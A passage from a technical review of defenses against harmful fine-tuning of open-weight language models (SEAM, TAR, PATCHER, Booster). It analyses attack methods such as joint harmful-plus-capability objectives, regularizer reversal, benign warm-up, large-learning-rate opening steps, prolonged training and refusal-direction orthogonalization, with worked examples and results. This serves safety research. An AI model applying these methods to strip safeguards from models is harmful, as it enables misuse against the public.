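At the two highest rates, the model's output collapsed into strings of function words and punctuation. At the lower rates, the model lost some accuracy but mostly kept refusing, as an anchoring defense is supposed to make it do. SEAM therefore combines the two strategies, and Wang and colleagues traced each effect to its source in an ablation that removed one loss at a time. Attacks left accuracy largely unchanged without the cosine term. They still reduced accuracy without the unlearning term, but by less. When the refusal term was removed, the released model was close to random guessing even before an attack.

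Harmless fine-tuning did not trigger the collapse. After training on four ordinary tasks, the SEAM-defended model did about as well as the undefended one. It scored 94.4% on sentiment classification, compared with 94.0% for the undefended model, and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 18.8%.

Wang and colleagues count a defended model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its accuracy stays above 30%, and they report that no attack in their main series on Llama-2 met this condition. A few of their other tests did. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the second-highest learning rate produced 17.5% harmfulness at 40.4% accuracy. On one with 8 billion, the second-lowest rate produced 12.6% at 35.5%. When they attacked Llama-2 with categories of harm left out of SEAM's training, the lowest rate produced 11.7% at 49.7%. These harmfulness scores are still well below the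 27% to 78% that undefended models reached under the same attacks. The accuracy threshold is also lenient, since random guessing on a four-choice test scores about 25%.

### The joint objective

An attacker who wants to keep the model capable can minimize both losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + w\, \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the attacker cares about capability. To compute $\mathcal{L}_c$, the attacker needs only harmless instructions with ordinary answers, which are freely available.

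Mixing harmless examples into the training data has nearly the same effect. If a fraction $p$ of the examples is harmful, the average loss is $p\mathcal{L}_h + (1-p)\mathcal{L}_c$, which is the joint objective with $w = (1-p)/p$, up to an overall scale factor. For example, $w = 1$ when half the data is harmful, and $w = 9$ when a tenth is. Research on fine-tuning services has long used such mixtures for a different reason. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* assumes that a customer hides harmful examples among ordinary ones, and the attack works because good performance on the customer's stated task conceals the loss of safety. With released weights there is nobody to deceive, so the harmless data serves only to protect capability. Research on released weights often leaves it out. For example, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced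 PATCHER, defines the attack as minimizing prediction error on harmful pairs alone.

A single training step shows how SEAM could resist the joint objective. Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and that their cosine is $c$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the two losses by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_h \approx -\eta\,(1 + wc), \qquad \Delta \mathcal{L}_c \approx -\eta\,(w + c)$$

If $c = -0.5$, both losses fall for any $w$ between 0.5 and 2. If $c = -0.9$, the range narrows to between 0.9 and about 1.1. If $c = -1$, the range disappears, and one loss can fall only if the other rises. So only exactly opposed gradients rule out a step that improves both. Wang and colleagues' main evidence that the gradients are opposed is a two-dimensional plot of gradients from one weight matrix in the middle of the model, in which SEAM's harmful and ordinary gradients separate. This plot can't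 show how close the cosine over all the weights is to −1.

A step that makes one loss temporarily worse may still lead somewhere good for the attacker, so the shape of the losses further away matters too. Imagine a model with just two parameters, $x$ and $y$, released at $(0, 0)$, with

$$\mathcal{L}_h = (x + y - 1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = x^2$$

The released model is fully capable ($\mathcal{L}_c = 0$) and safe ($\mathcal{L}_h = 1$). The harmful loss depends only on the sum $x + y$, so its gradient is the same for both parameters. Gradient descent on the harmful loss alone therefore raises them equally and stops at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the harmful loss is zero but the capability loss is 0.25. Raising only $y$, to 1, would have made the model just as harmful without reducing its capability.

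Descent on the joint objective finds that solution. With $w = 1$ and steps of $\eta = 0.1$, it first follows the same diagonal, because the capability loss has no slope at $x = 0$. In three steps, $x$ climbs to about 0.30 and the capability loss reaches 0.09. The capability loss then pulls $x$ back toward 0 while $y$ keeps rising. After 50 steps, the model is within 0.02 of $(0, 1)$, where both losses are zero.

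If the capability loss is instead $(x + y)^2$, no point makes both losses zero, because the harmful loss is zero only where $x + y = 1$ and the capability loss is zero only where $x + y = 0$. Everywhere between those two lines, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

| Capability loss | Attacker minimizes | End point | Harmful loss | Capability loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
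| $x^2$ | Harmful loss only | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
| $x^2$ | Both, $w = 1$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| $(x+y)^2$ | Harmful loss only | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| $(x+y)^2$ | Both, $w = 1$ | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The joint objective reaches a fully harmful and fully capable model only if the coupling is not global, meaning that it fails at some setting of the parameters. Even global coupling may not stop the attacker. In the last row, both losses are 0.25, a compromise that an attacker with thresholds $\tau_h = \tau_c = 0.3$ would accept.

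In a real language model, the coupling between harmfulness and lost capability cannot hold for all weights. After an ordinary harmful attack, the undefended Llama-2 scored 77.5% on harmfulness and kept 50.6% accuracy, so some weights make this model both harmful and capable. SEAM changes the model's weights but not its architecture, so an attacker who starts from the defended model could in principle still reach those weights, and the defense can only make them hard to reach.

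### SideStepper

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested the joint objective under the name SideStepper. They gave the two losses equal weight and trained for three passes over 10,000 harmful examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. The ordinary instructions contained no safety training, so they did not teach the model to refuse again. They attacked Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP and SDD on three open-weight models each, and SAM-unlearning on one published model. A classifier then judged the attacked models' answers to 18,189 harmful prompts that were not in the training data.

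Against all six defenses, SideStepper raised the share of harmful answers, by 0.200 to 0.738 depending on the defense and the model, while average accuracy on four general tests stayed nearly the same. One run took about an hour on a single graphics processor. Zloczower and colleagues used the same settings against every defense, so SideStepper is a fixed attack, although they designed it using what they had learned about the defenses as a group.

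It is less clear that the second objective was responsible. The natural control is an identical run with $w = 0$, but the paper has no such run across the six defenses. In an appendix, Zloczower and colleagues repeated the attack that each defense's designers had used, with new harmful data. They reason that if a defense withstands that attack but fails against SideStepper, the adaptive attack must be the cause. The table shows the increase in the share of harmful answers under those original attacks.

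| Defense | Data in the original attack | Llama-2 | Qwen3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | 10% harmful | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| Vaccine | 10% harmful | −0.002 | 0.025 | 0.636 |
| Booster | 10% harmful | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.340 |
| VAA | 10% harmful | 0.565 | 0.439 | 0.684 |
| SDD | Harmful only | 0.570 | 0.689 | 0.785 |

VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning failed on every model, so the comparison can't show that a second objective was necessary to break them. With SAM-unlearning, harmful answers rose by 0.675 after an attack with only harmful data. The original attack did better than SideStepper against VAA on Qwen3 and against SDD on Llama-3.1, where the increase of 0.785 exceeds SideStepper's maximum. An adaptive attack should outperform the standard ones, so these two results suggest that SideStepper's settings were poorly suited to those models.

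SDD is a self-destruction defense, so accuracy should have collapsed when the attack trained on 100 harmful examples with no ordinary tasks to protect capability. Instead, accuracy fell by at most 0.019, while harmful answers rose by at least 0.57. The attack therefore did not need a second objective to prevent collapse on these three models.

CTRAP held on all three models in the appendix, Vaccine on two of them, and Booster partly. SideStepper might have made the difference in these cases, but the original attacks on these defenses already used 90% harmless data, which corresponds to $w = 9$. SideStepper lowered that weight to 1 and also changed the amount of data and the training settings. For example, the original attack on CTRAP used 500 examples, 50 of them harmful, while SideStepper used 10,000 harmful examples. This increase in harmful data could explain the extra harm even if the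 capability term had no effect.

Zloczower and colleagues made one direct comparison, on Qwen3 protected by Vaccine. They ran one attack on harmful loss alone and another on the joint objective, each for five passes through the data. The harmful-only attack stalled, with harmful loss falling from 1.96 after the first pass to 1.93 after the fifth. In the joint attack, it fell from 1.79 to 1.74. These final losses correspond to the model giving the correct next token of a harmful answer an average probability of about 15% after the harmful-only attack and 18% after the joint attack. It is surprising that adding a second objective improved the fit to the harmful data, and if the result is general, a second objective helps against anchoring defenses too.

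One possible reason is that ordinary instruction data also weakens refusals, since even harmless fine-tuning can degrade a model's safety training. Another is that the joint attack may have trained more. Across the paper's experiments, a typical mixed-objective run took 1.11 hours of computing, compared with 0.43 hours for a typical simple run. Zloczower and colleagues took the loss measurements to plot the loss surface, and they filled in part of the plot by interpolation. The measurements come from a small batch of examples and a single defended model. They are a hint that the joint objective can help, but they are too limited to explain the results on all six defenses.

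The first version extends its conclusion to RepNoise, TAR and SEAM but reports no SideStepper results for any of them. Its only detail about running SEAM is in a note on computing resources, which lists two graphics processors as a requirement for the code. The lack of SEAM results is unfortunate because SEAM's design makes it the most obvious target for this attack.

Zloczower and colleagues later rewrote *One Step to the Side* and retitled it *A Few Steps Further*. The revision drops SideStepper and a second adaptive attack, Kick-Settle, which changed the learning rate during training. They explain that they now vary only the length of the attack so that nobody can attribute a defense's weakening to a stronger or defense-specific attack, but they give no reason for removing the earlier results. The longer attacks supply part of the missing control, since they made every defended model more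 harmful without a second objective.

### SEAM's own tests

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against both forms of the joint objective. In one test, they trained on a mix of harmful and ordinary data in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. In the other, they kept the full harmful attack and added a capability term with a weight of up to 0.20. Both tests used Llama-2 at the second-lowest learning rate. The table shows results, in percent, for the plain attack and the most demanding setting of each test.

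| Attack | Corresponding $w$ | Undefended: harmfulness | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data only | 0 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Capability term with weight 0.20 | 0.2 | 65.7 | 9.4 | 44.6 |
| Mixed data, 20% harmful | 4 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 50.8 |

SEAM passed both tests by its designers' standard and did far better than the undefended model. The tests were informative because each attack was strong enough to undo ordinary safety training almost completely.

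The mixed-data test provides little evidence about self-destruction, though. SEAM's accuracy stayed between 50.7% and 52.6% at every share of harmful data, about where it had been before the attack, although Wang and colleagues describe the loss of capability as growing with that share. The harmless data did protect the model from collapse, as expected from the joint objective, but the harmful half of the attack failed. SEAM's resistance here must come from something other than collapse, most likely the unlearning and refusal terms, which make the model start further from harmful answers.

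As the weight on the added capability term increased, both numbers moved in the attacker's favor: harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4%, just under the 10% limit, and accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.6%. The largest weight Wang and colleagues tested was 0.20. SideStepper's equal weighting falls between that and the 4 used in the mixed-data test, so neither test covers it. In the two-parameter example, a weight of 0.2 leads to the same harmful and capable point as a weight of 1, but takes about four times as many steps because the pull back toward capability is weaker. SEAM's tests with the capability term ran for 250 steps, the same as the plain attack. They show that a small correction isn't enough in a short run, but not what a balanced objective would do in a longer one.

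At the three intermediate settings, SEAM's harmfulness is the same in the mixed-data test as in the test with the capability term (5.5%, 5.5% and 9.1%), even though the attacks differ and the undefended model's scores differ widely between the two tests. This could be coincidence or a copying error, but it is a reason to repeat both tests.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to repair a model that had already collapsed under attack. They trained it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, using ordinary data, harmful data or an equal mixture of the two. The repairs restored little of the lost capability, and harmfulness stayed near zero. An attacker apparently can't let a SEAM-protected model collapse and then repair it. The experiment didn't test training on both objectives from the start, which would aim to avoid the collapse.

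Wang and colleagues also added random noise to each gradient during harmful training, to test whether SEAM works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient exactly. SEAM still worked with the noise. At the second-highest learning rate, accuracy stayed between 24% and 26% and harmfulness below 2% at every noise level. But the attack had already destroyed the model without noise, and noise that averages to zero leaves the general direction of training unchanged and gives the attacker no way to protect capability. The test checks that the trap isn't fragile, but passing it is weak evidence that SEAM would stop an attacker who knows how the trap works.

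One of the remaining training-based tests froze the model's middle layers, which researchers often regard as critical. This reduced the loss of accuracy at most learning rates, but harmfulness stayed below 7%. Another test trained the model for up to 50,000 steps at very small learning rates. The best result for the attacker was 9.9% harmfulness with 39.2% accuracy, and the model collapsed in the longest runs.

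### Attacking the regularizer

A regularizer is an extra term that a trainer adds to a loss to give the model some desired property. SEAM's cosine is one. An attacker who knows the term can put it into the attack with the opposite sign, so that training undoes the property the defender installed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mu\, R_{\text{def}}(\theta)$$

Here $R_{\text{def}}$ is the term the defender minimized, and $\mu$ is the weight the attacker gives to reversing it. This looks like the attack most closely tailored to the defense possible, since it targets the quantity the defense relies on.

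Wang and colleagues tested this approach on SEAM and called it a reversal attack. They set $\mu = 0.01$, the same size as the weight in the defense. Minimizing the combined loss raises the cosine between the two gradients, which should turn them back toward each other. SEAM withstood the attack at all five learning rates. Harmfulness peaked at 8.2%, at the second-lowest rate. Although the reversal attack was designed to counter SEAM, it reduced accuracy more than the plain attack did, to 35.5% rather than 42.7% at that rate and to 25.6% rather than 39.3% at the next rate up.

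Their explanation is that the loss surface is too irregular for an attacker to retrace the path that training took into the trap. A simpler possibility is that the cosine is the wrong target. An image detector checks every input, so an attacker has to get past its statistic, but SEAM's cosine term is used only during the defender's training. Nothing measures it after release, so the attacker doesn't need to change it as long as both losses come down.

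In the two-parameter example with capability loss $x^2$, the cosine between the two gradients is about −0.71 wherever $x$ is positive and $x + y$ is less than 1. Because the cosine is constant in this region, it has no slope, and adding it to the attack changes nothing there. Training on the joint objective still passes through the region and ends with both losses at zero. SEAM's success against the reversal attack therefore does not rule out failure against a joint attack. Wang and colleagues report only one version of the reversal attack, but a reversal term could also be given a different weight or combined with a capability term.

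Weight orthogonalization, which uses neither a second objective nor a reversed one, did defeat SEAM in one test. It edits the weights directly to remove an internal direction associated with refusal, and it succeeded on 98% of prompts against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. SEAM's coupling works against attacks that follow the harmful gradient, and this one doesn't. Further training on 500 examples with more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%, so the weakness may be partly repairable, though by a different defense rather than by the coupling.

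Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger tests remain, particularly attacks that optimize for a specific harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities. This is the most practical form of the joint objective. An attacker with one purpose needs only a narrow set of harmful answers and can choose ordinary data related to the abilities that purpose requires. Wang and colleagues used broad harmful data throughout, and they took the ordinary data in their attacks from the same public collection they had used to train the defense.

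## Changing the order and length of training

An attacker can also change the training schedule without changing the loss. The schedule covers the order of the data, the size of the steps, and when training stops. Look-ahead defenses are open to such attacks because a defender must choose a schedule for any attack it simulates. Three of these defenses use quite different schedules.

| Defense | Simulated length | Simulated data order | Simulated step size |
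|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1 step | Harmful data only | One fixed length |
| TAR (biosecurity version) | 64 steps | Harmful data only, or harmless data first | Two learning rates |
| PATCHER | 300 steps | Harmful data only | One learning rate |

A schedule change is defense-aware when the tester chooses it based on what the defender simulated. For example, the tester could train for far more than 64 steps against TAR, or use a learning rate that PATCHER's simulation left out. Trying many learning rates in the hope that one works is a broad search, which needs no knowledge of the defense.

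A defense can overfit to the simulated attacker. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four defenses by changing one part of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the method of adaptation, or the model's initialization. These changes substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the defended model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an undefended one. Most of the experiments used image generators and image classifiers, but some used language models.

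### How TAR simulates an attack

Tamirisa and colleagues build TAR in two stages. In the first, they suppress hazardous knowledge without trying to make the suppression durable. They train the model to align its internal activations on hazardous text with fixed random vectors, one for each token, while still predicting harmless text well.

The second stage uses two nested loops. The inner loop simulates the attacker: it starts from the current weights $\theta$, fine-tunes for 64 steps, mostly on hazardous text, and arrives at attacked weights $\theta'$. The outer loop then updates the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less:

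$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\lambda_{\text{TR}} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right)$$

The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the model still performs poorly on the hazardous material after the attack. The other term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text. For the knowledge safeguards, Tamirisa and colleagues repeat the outer update 750 times.

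An exact gradient would have to trace how a small change in $\theta$ affects every step of the simulated attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed displacement, so they compute the gradient at $\theta'$ and apply it to $\theta$. They also save compute by evaluating the loss at intermediate points of one 64-step run, for example after every fourth step, instead of simulating many shorter attacks separately.

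The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ affected how many steps of the simulated attack the defense could block. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried the negative of the attacker's own loss, which the earlier defense MLAC used. The model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few inner steps, but the simulated attacker then recovered. They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Training for high entropy after the attack eventually blocked the simulated attacker along the whole 64-step path.

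The researchers removed one stage at a time to see what each contributes. They tested biosecurity knowledge with four-choice questions, on which an undefended Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% and guessing scores 25%. With only the first stage, the model scored 27.3% at release, but attacks raised that to 61.6% on average. With only the second, it scored 47.3% at release and 35.5% after attacks. With both, it scored 28.1% at release and 35.2% after attacks. Nearly all the resistance to tampering therefore comes from the simulated attacks in the second stage, and the first stage mainly makes the model safe at release.

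### TAR's own test suite

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity safeguard in 26 ways and the chemical and cybersecurity safeguards in 24 ways each. By default, an attack lasted 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The attacks varied in optimizer, learning rate and its schedule, batch size (examples per step) and training data, and some used LoRA. They ran each attack three times with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show how the defense reduces accuracy before any attack.

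| Hazardous knowledge | Undefended | TAR at release | TAR after attacks (average) | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Four other safeguards had biosecurity scores between 61.3% and 66.0% after the same attacks, so TAR was a large improvement. It also lowered general accuracy by about 11 points. A smaller weight on the tamper-resistance term reduced this loss, leaving the biosecurity model with 62.5% general accuracy, but raised its score after attacks to 39.9%.

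The attacks that had some success used LoRA or learning rates outside the simulated range. The defense had simulated only attacks that used full fine-tuning. The only unsimulated learning rate in the suite was a tenth of the lower simulated rate, so in these tests the defense was weaker against smaller steps.

An average over 26 attacks can hide such failures. If four attacks had restored the full 70.5% and the other 22 had left the model at about 29%, the average would still be 35.2%. The biosecurity suite contains two LoRA attacks and two at the small learning rate. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the resistance to these as varying, so the four may not all have succeeded fully. A real attacker, however, would use the best of them. Two other attacks train only on harmless data and are unlikely to restore much hazardous knowledge, which also lowers the average.

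In cases where TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general accuracy was also low, so TAR partly behaves like a self-destruction defense. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving capability is the attacker's problem. But none of the attacks in their suite uses a joint objective, which would train on hazardous and harmless data together to try to preserve capability.

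TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After five attacks, prompts designed to bypass refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The defended model's conversation score was 6.3 before the attacks, compared with 8.1 without the defense.

### Benign warm-up

A look-ahead defense shapes what happens when harmful training starts from the released weights. Suppose that the attacker first trains on harmless data, which moves the weights by $\Delta$. If the move is small, the harmful gradient at the new starting point is approximately

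$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{def}} + \Delta) \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{def}}) + H\Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss. Booster makes the first term on the right small, but its objective puts no direct limit on $H\Delta$. Harmless training can therefore give harmful training a slope to follow.

This can happen without any visible loss of safety. Take a model with two parameters, released at $(0, 0)$, with

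$$\mathcal{L}_h = (1 - xy)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = (1 - x)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on a harmless task that the model has yet to learn. At release the harmful loss is 1 and its gradient is exactly zero, so harmful training gets nowhere. Training on the harmless task moves $x$ to 1 and leaves $y$ at 0. The harmful loss is still 1, and a safety test would find no change, but the loss now falls as $y$ rises. Ten steps of harmful training at $\eta = 0.1$ then bring it below 0.001, while the task loss rises only to about 0.06.

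Testing safety right after harmless fine-tuning can't detect this problem. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Honest users could therefore teach the model economics with little gain in biosecurity accuracy, but the researchers didn't go on to train the economics-trained model on harmful data.

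An attack that trained on harmless data and then on hazardous data broke earlier versions of TAR. When the simulated attacks did not include this sequence, two 500-step versions of the attack raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% on average. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a 64-step version to the inner loop, which switched from harmless to hazardous data at a random point, on average about two-thirds of the way through. Accuracy after the same two attacks fell to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two sequence attacks account for only about 2 of those 10 points, so the extra simulation also helped against other attacks.

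A warm-up may not have caused the original failure. The paper's name for the attack implies harmless training followed by hazardous training, but the appendix describes the test version in the opposite order, with hazardous data for the first 40% of the steps and harmless data for the rest. If the appendix is right, the attack was not a warm-up. Either way, the defense failed against a data order that the defender had not simulated, and simulating a similar order fixed it. Because of that fix, the published result on these two attacks tests the defense against a known threat, which is weaker evidence than a test against a new one.

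*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* contains a clearer test. The researchers fine-tuned defended models for 1,600 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then for 400 steps on harmful examples from the public data set BeaverTails. They also ran the two phases in the opposite order. Their default attack lasts 2,000 steps and mixes four mathematics problems with every harmful example, so all three attacks involve about the same amount of harmful training. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts on which each attack succeeded, averaged over three sets of prompts. The reference model has only ordinary safety training.

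| Attack | Reference | PATCHER | Booster | Vaccine | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout (default) | 51.1 | 20.9 | 54.9 | 64.3 | 88.1 |
| Harmless, then harmful | 44.5 | 30.8 | 63.5 | 75.5 | 87.7 |
| Harmful, then harmless | 30.2 | 21.9 | 40.9 | 72.6 | 74.8 |

The warm-up was less effective than the default against the reference model but more effective against PATCHER, Booster and Vaccine. PATCHER's lead over the reference shrank from about 30 points to 14. TAR was already close to the ceiling with the default. A generally stronger attack would have done better against the reference too, so the results suggest the warm-up exploits something about the defenses.

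The default figures are averages over five runs, but the paper gives no spread for the two sequences. It also reports no run with the 400 harmful steps alone, which would separate the effect of the warm-up from that of concentrating the harmful data. The researchers explain the difference between the two sequences by saying that finishing on harmless data partly restores safety, while finishing on harmful data lets the damage accumulate.

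### A large initial step

Kick-Settle, which Zloczower and colleagues introduced alongside SideStepper, trains on harmful data alone and begins with a few very large steps. A defender who simulates small steps shapes the loss close to the released weights, and the large steps might carry the model past that region. The learning rate is 50 to 100 times its usual value for a short opening phase, then returns to normal and gradually decays to a hundredth of the usual value.

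A high learning rate can move a model a long way even across a plateau. These attacks use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move. The small harmful gradient that Booster aims for therefore slows AdamW less than it would slow plain gradient descent. But the large steps can damage the model's general abilities before the gentler phase begins.

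Zloczower and colleagues tested Kick-Settle only on SDD. The share of harmful answers rose by 0.639 on Llama-2, 0.709 on Qwen3 and 0.662 on Llama-3.1. Average accuracy on general tests fell by 0.032, 0.010 and 0.076, respectively. They took these results as confirmation that the defense controls only a local region around the expected attack.

SDD was a poor choice for showing this. It simulates no attack, so it has no simulated step size for Kick-Settle to exceed. It had also already failed against its designers' own attack, which on Llama-3.1 caused more harm than Kick-Settle and reduced accuracy less. Booster or TAR would have been a better test, ideally with a second run on the same data without the opening phase.

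The PATCHER paper came closer to such a test by raising the learning rate for the whole attack. PATCHER simulates attacks at a single learning rate, and the default test uses the same one.

| Learning rate, relative to the simulated one | Reference: attack success (%) | PATCHER: attack success (%) | PATCHER's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 51.1 | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| 2 times | 57.3 | 44.7 | 12.6 |
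| 5 times | 79.9 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| 10 times | 70.2 | 59.1 | 11.1 |

Doubling the learning rate more than doubled the attack's success against PATCHER but raised it only slightly against the reference model. The researchers acknowledge the weakness and suggest simulating several learning rates, as TAR does. They do not report how capable the models were after these attacks. High learning rates can ruin a model, so it isn't clear how many of the successes would meet the joint success condition.

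### Continued training

The simplest way to depart from a simulated schedule is to keep training after it ends. The two-parameter model shows why a short test can mislead. Suppose the defender doesn't quite reach the flat point and releases the model at $(0.01, 0.01)$, where harmful training has a very slight slope to follow. With $\eta = 0.1$, each early step multiplies both parameters by about 1.2, which at first barely changes the loss. After 15 steps the harmful loss is still above 0.95, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that the defense works, but by step 30 the loss is below 0.01.

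The TAR paper tested for this kind of delayed failure by varying the length of the inner loop. It trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated attack steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps with hazardous biology text held out of training. In every case the attacker's loss plateaued and then dropped. Longer simulations made the plateau higher and longer.

The protection lasted much longer than the simulation, which the locality argument doesn't predict. In one 1,000-step attack on the 64-step version, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100. The same attack succeeded against LLMU, an unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps.

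How long the defense holds depends on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times, changing only how the software shuffled the data. The loss stayed flat for about 500 steps each time, but after that the runs diverged. They had missed this in the first release because a software fault overrode their random seeds, so the tests used only shuffling orders that had already been used to train the defense. They found the fault after outside testers reported that the results changed with the order. The attacks in the published suite run for 500 steps, so they end at about the point where the defense stops being reliable.

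Zloczower and colleagues applied continued training to more defenses. They ran 72 long attacks on six defenses, and every defended model ended up more harmful than at release. Each attack lasted 3,375 steps, during which they scored the model at 21 points. They plotted the scores as cost curves, which show harmfulness against the amount of harmful training. If a defense only delays the attacker, its curve resembles the undefended model's but lies further to the right, and the horizontal gap between them measures the extra training the attacker needs.

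An attack of 3,375 steps is far longer than the single step that Booster and CTRAP simulate. TAR and PATCHER train against a simulated run of several steps, but none of the six defenses here does. The curves therefore show that short simulations don't protect against long attacks, but not how much a longer simulation would help.

They may also overstate how much training an attacker needs. The learning rate started at zero and climbed for the first 337 steps, so the earliest steps barely changed the model. The rate then decayed on a schedule planned for the full run. An attacker who could run only 500 steps would plan the schedule for 500 and might do more harm by step 500 than the curve shows. The comparison between defended and undefended models is fairer, since both used the same schedule.

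### PATCHER's longer simulation

PATCHER's answer to these attacks is a longer simulated one. It simulates 300 steps of harmful training and uses the resulting attack vector $\delta$ for the next 1,000 updates, whereas TAR runs a new inner loop for each one. Each update minimizes

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the prediction error on safe answers to harmful prompts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, safety before and after the simulated attack counts equally. The whole cycle repeats 15 times.

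The cost of reuse is that $\delta$ becomes out of date as the model changes. The paper's first bound linked the error in the defender's gradient to the gap between the simulated and real attack lengths. A second bound covers reuse. If the simulated and real attacks both take $T$ steps and the defender reuses $\delta$ for $m$ updates, then for a small learning rate, approximately,

$$\sigma \lesssim B + (\eta M_- T)(\eta M_+ m)$$

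Here $B$ is the error that remains without reuse, roughly $\eta M_- T$. If both products in parentheses are 0.1, reuse adds 0.01 to an error bound of about 0.1. But if $\eta M_+ m$ approaches 1, the added term becomes as large as $B$, and the approximation no longer holds.

The experimental results are partly consistent with both bounds. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved the defense, but lengthening it further added little. The researchers suggest that the simulated and real paths diverge because they use different data, so extra steps along the simulated path become less relevant. Reusing each vector for 200, 500 or 1,000 updates gave average attack success rates of 13%, 14% and 21%, respectively. The main experiments used 1,000, the setting at which PATCHER was weakest of the three. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55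 times when the attack and defense ran in parallel on separate processors.

In the main tests on a small Qwen model, PATCHER beat the reference model and every rival defense, even though the attacks lasted 2,000 steps and the ones it had simulated lasted only 300. It also did best on two larger models, but gave them less protection than the small one. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, attacks succeeded on 56%, 26% and 56% of prompts in the three test sets, compared with 91%, 48% and 91% for the reference model.

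TAR's very poor scores in these comparisons may be partly due to how the researchers trained it. For the Qwen models, they used batches of 4 examples, while TAR's designers used 64 for their simulated attacks. They ran out of memory when training it on Llama, so they tested the version that TAR's designers had released. That version did better than the reference on two of the three test sets, though it came from a different starting model.

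The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on which model judges the answers. With the main judge, a Qwen model, average attack success was 51.1% for the reference and 20.9% for PATCHER. When four other models judged the same attack, it was between 13.5% and 21.6% for the reference and between 10.2% and 16.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER still did best with every judge, but its lead fell from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6.

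A student hand-labeled 650 answers, and the labels agreed fairly well with the main judge's. On each test set, the student agreed with between 74% and 81% of the judge's harmful labels. The paper doesn't break the student's labels down by defense, so they can't show how large the gap is. The paper names no other judge for the adaptive tests, so the same doubt probably applies to the results on warm-up and learning rate.

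The remaining adaptive tests vary the harmless data, the optimizer and the loss. The figures are average attack success in percent.

| Change to the default attack | Reference | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmless data: general instructions | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Harmless data: programming | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Batch size doubled | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| Batch size quadrupled | 31.9 | 19.7 |
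| Optimizer: RMSProp | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Optimizer: Muon | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate decays over the run | 39.8 | 28.0 |
| Learning rate ramps up at the start | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| 200 steps of unlearning refusals first | 21.3 | 28.1 |
| 500 steps of unlearning refusals first | 36.5 | 29.9 |
| Preference training first, weaker constraint | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Preference training first, stronger constraint | 40.7 | 42.1 |

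PATCHER did better than the reference in all but two rows, but its lead was at most half as large as in the default attack. Some of the changes are hardly adaptive. For example, an attacker has no reason to prefer Muon, which was almost useless against both models. The rows are most informative where PATCHER's score rose sharply while the reference's stayed about the same, as when general instructions replaced mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that general instructions are more similar to the harmful examples and so interfere more with what PATCHER has learned.

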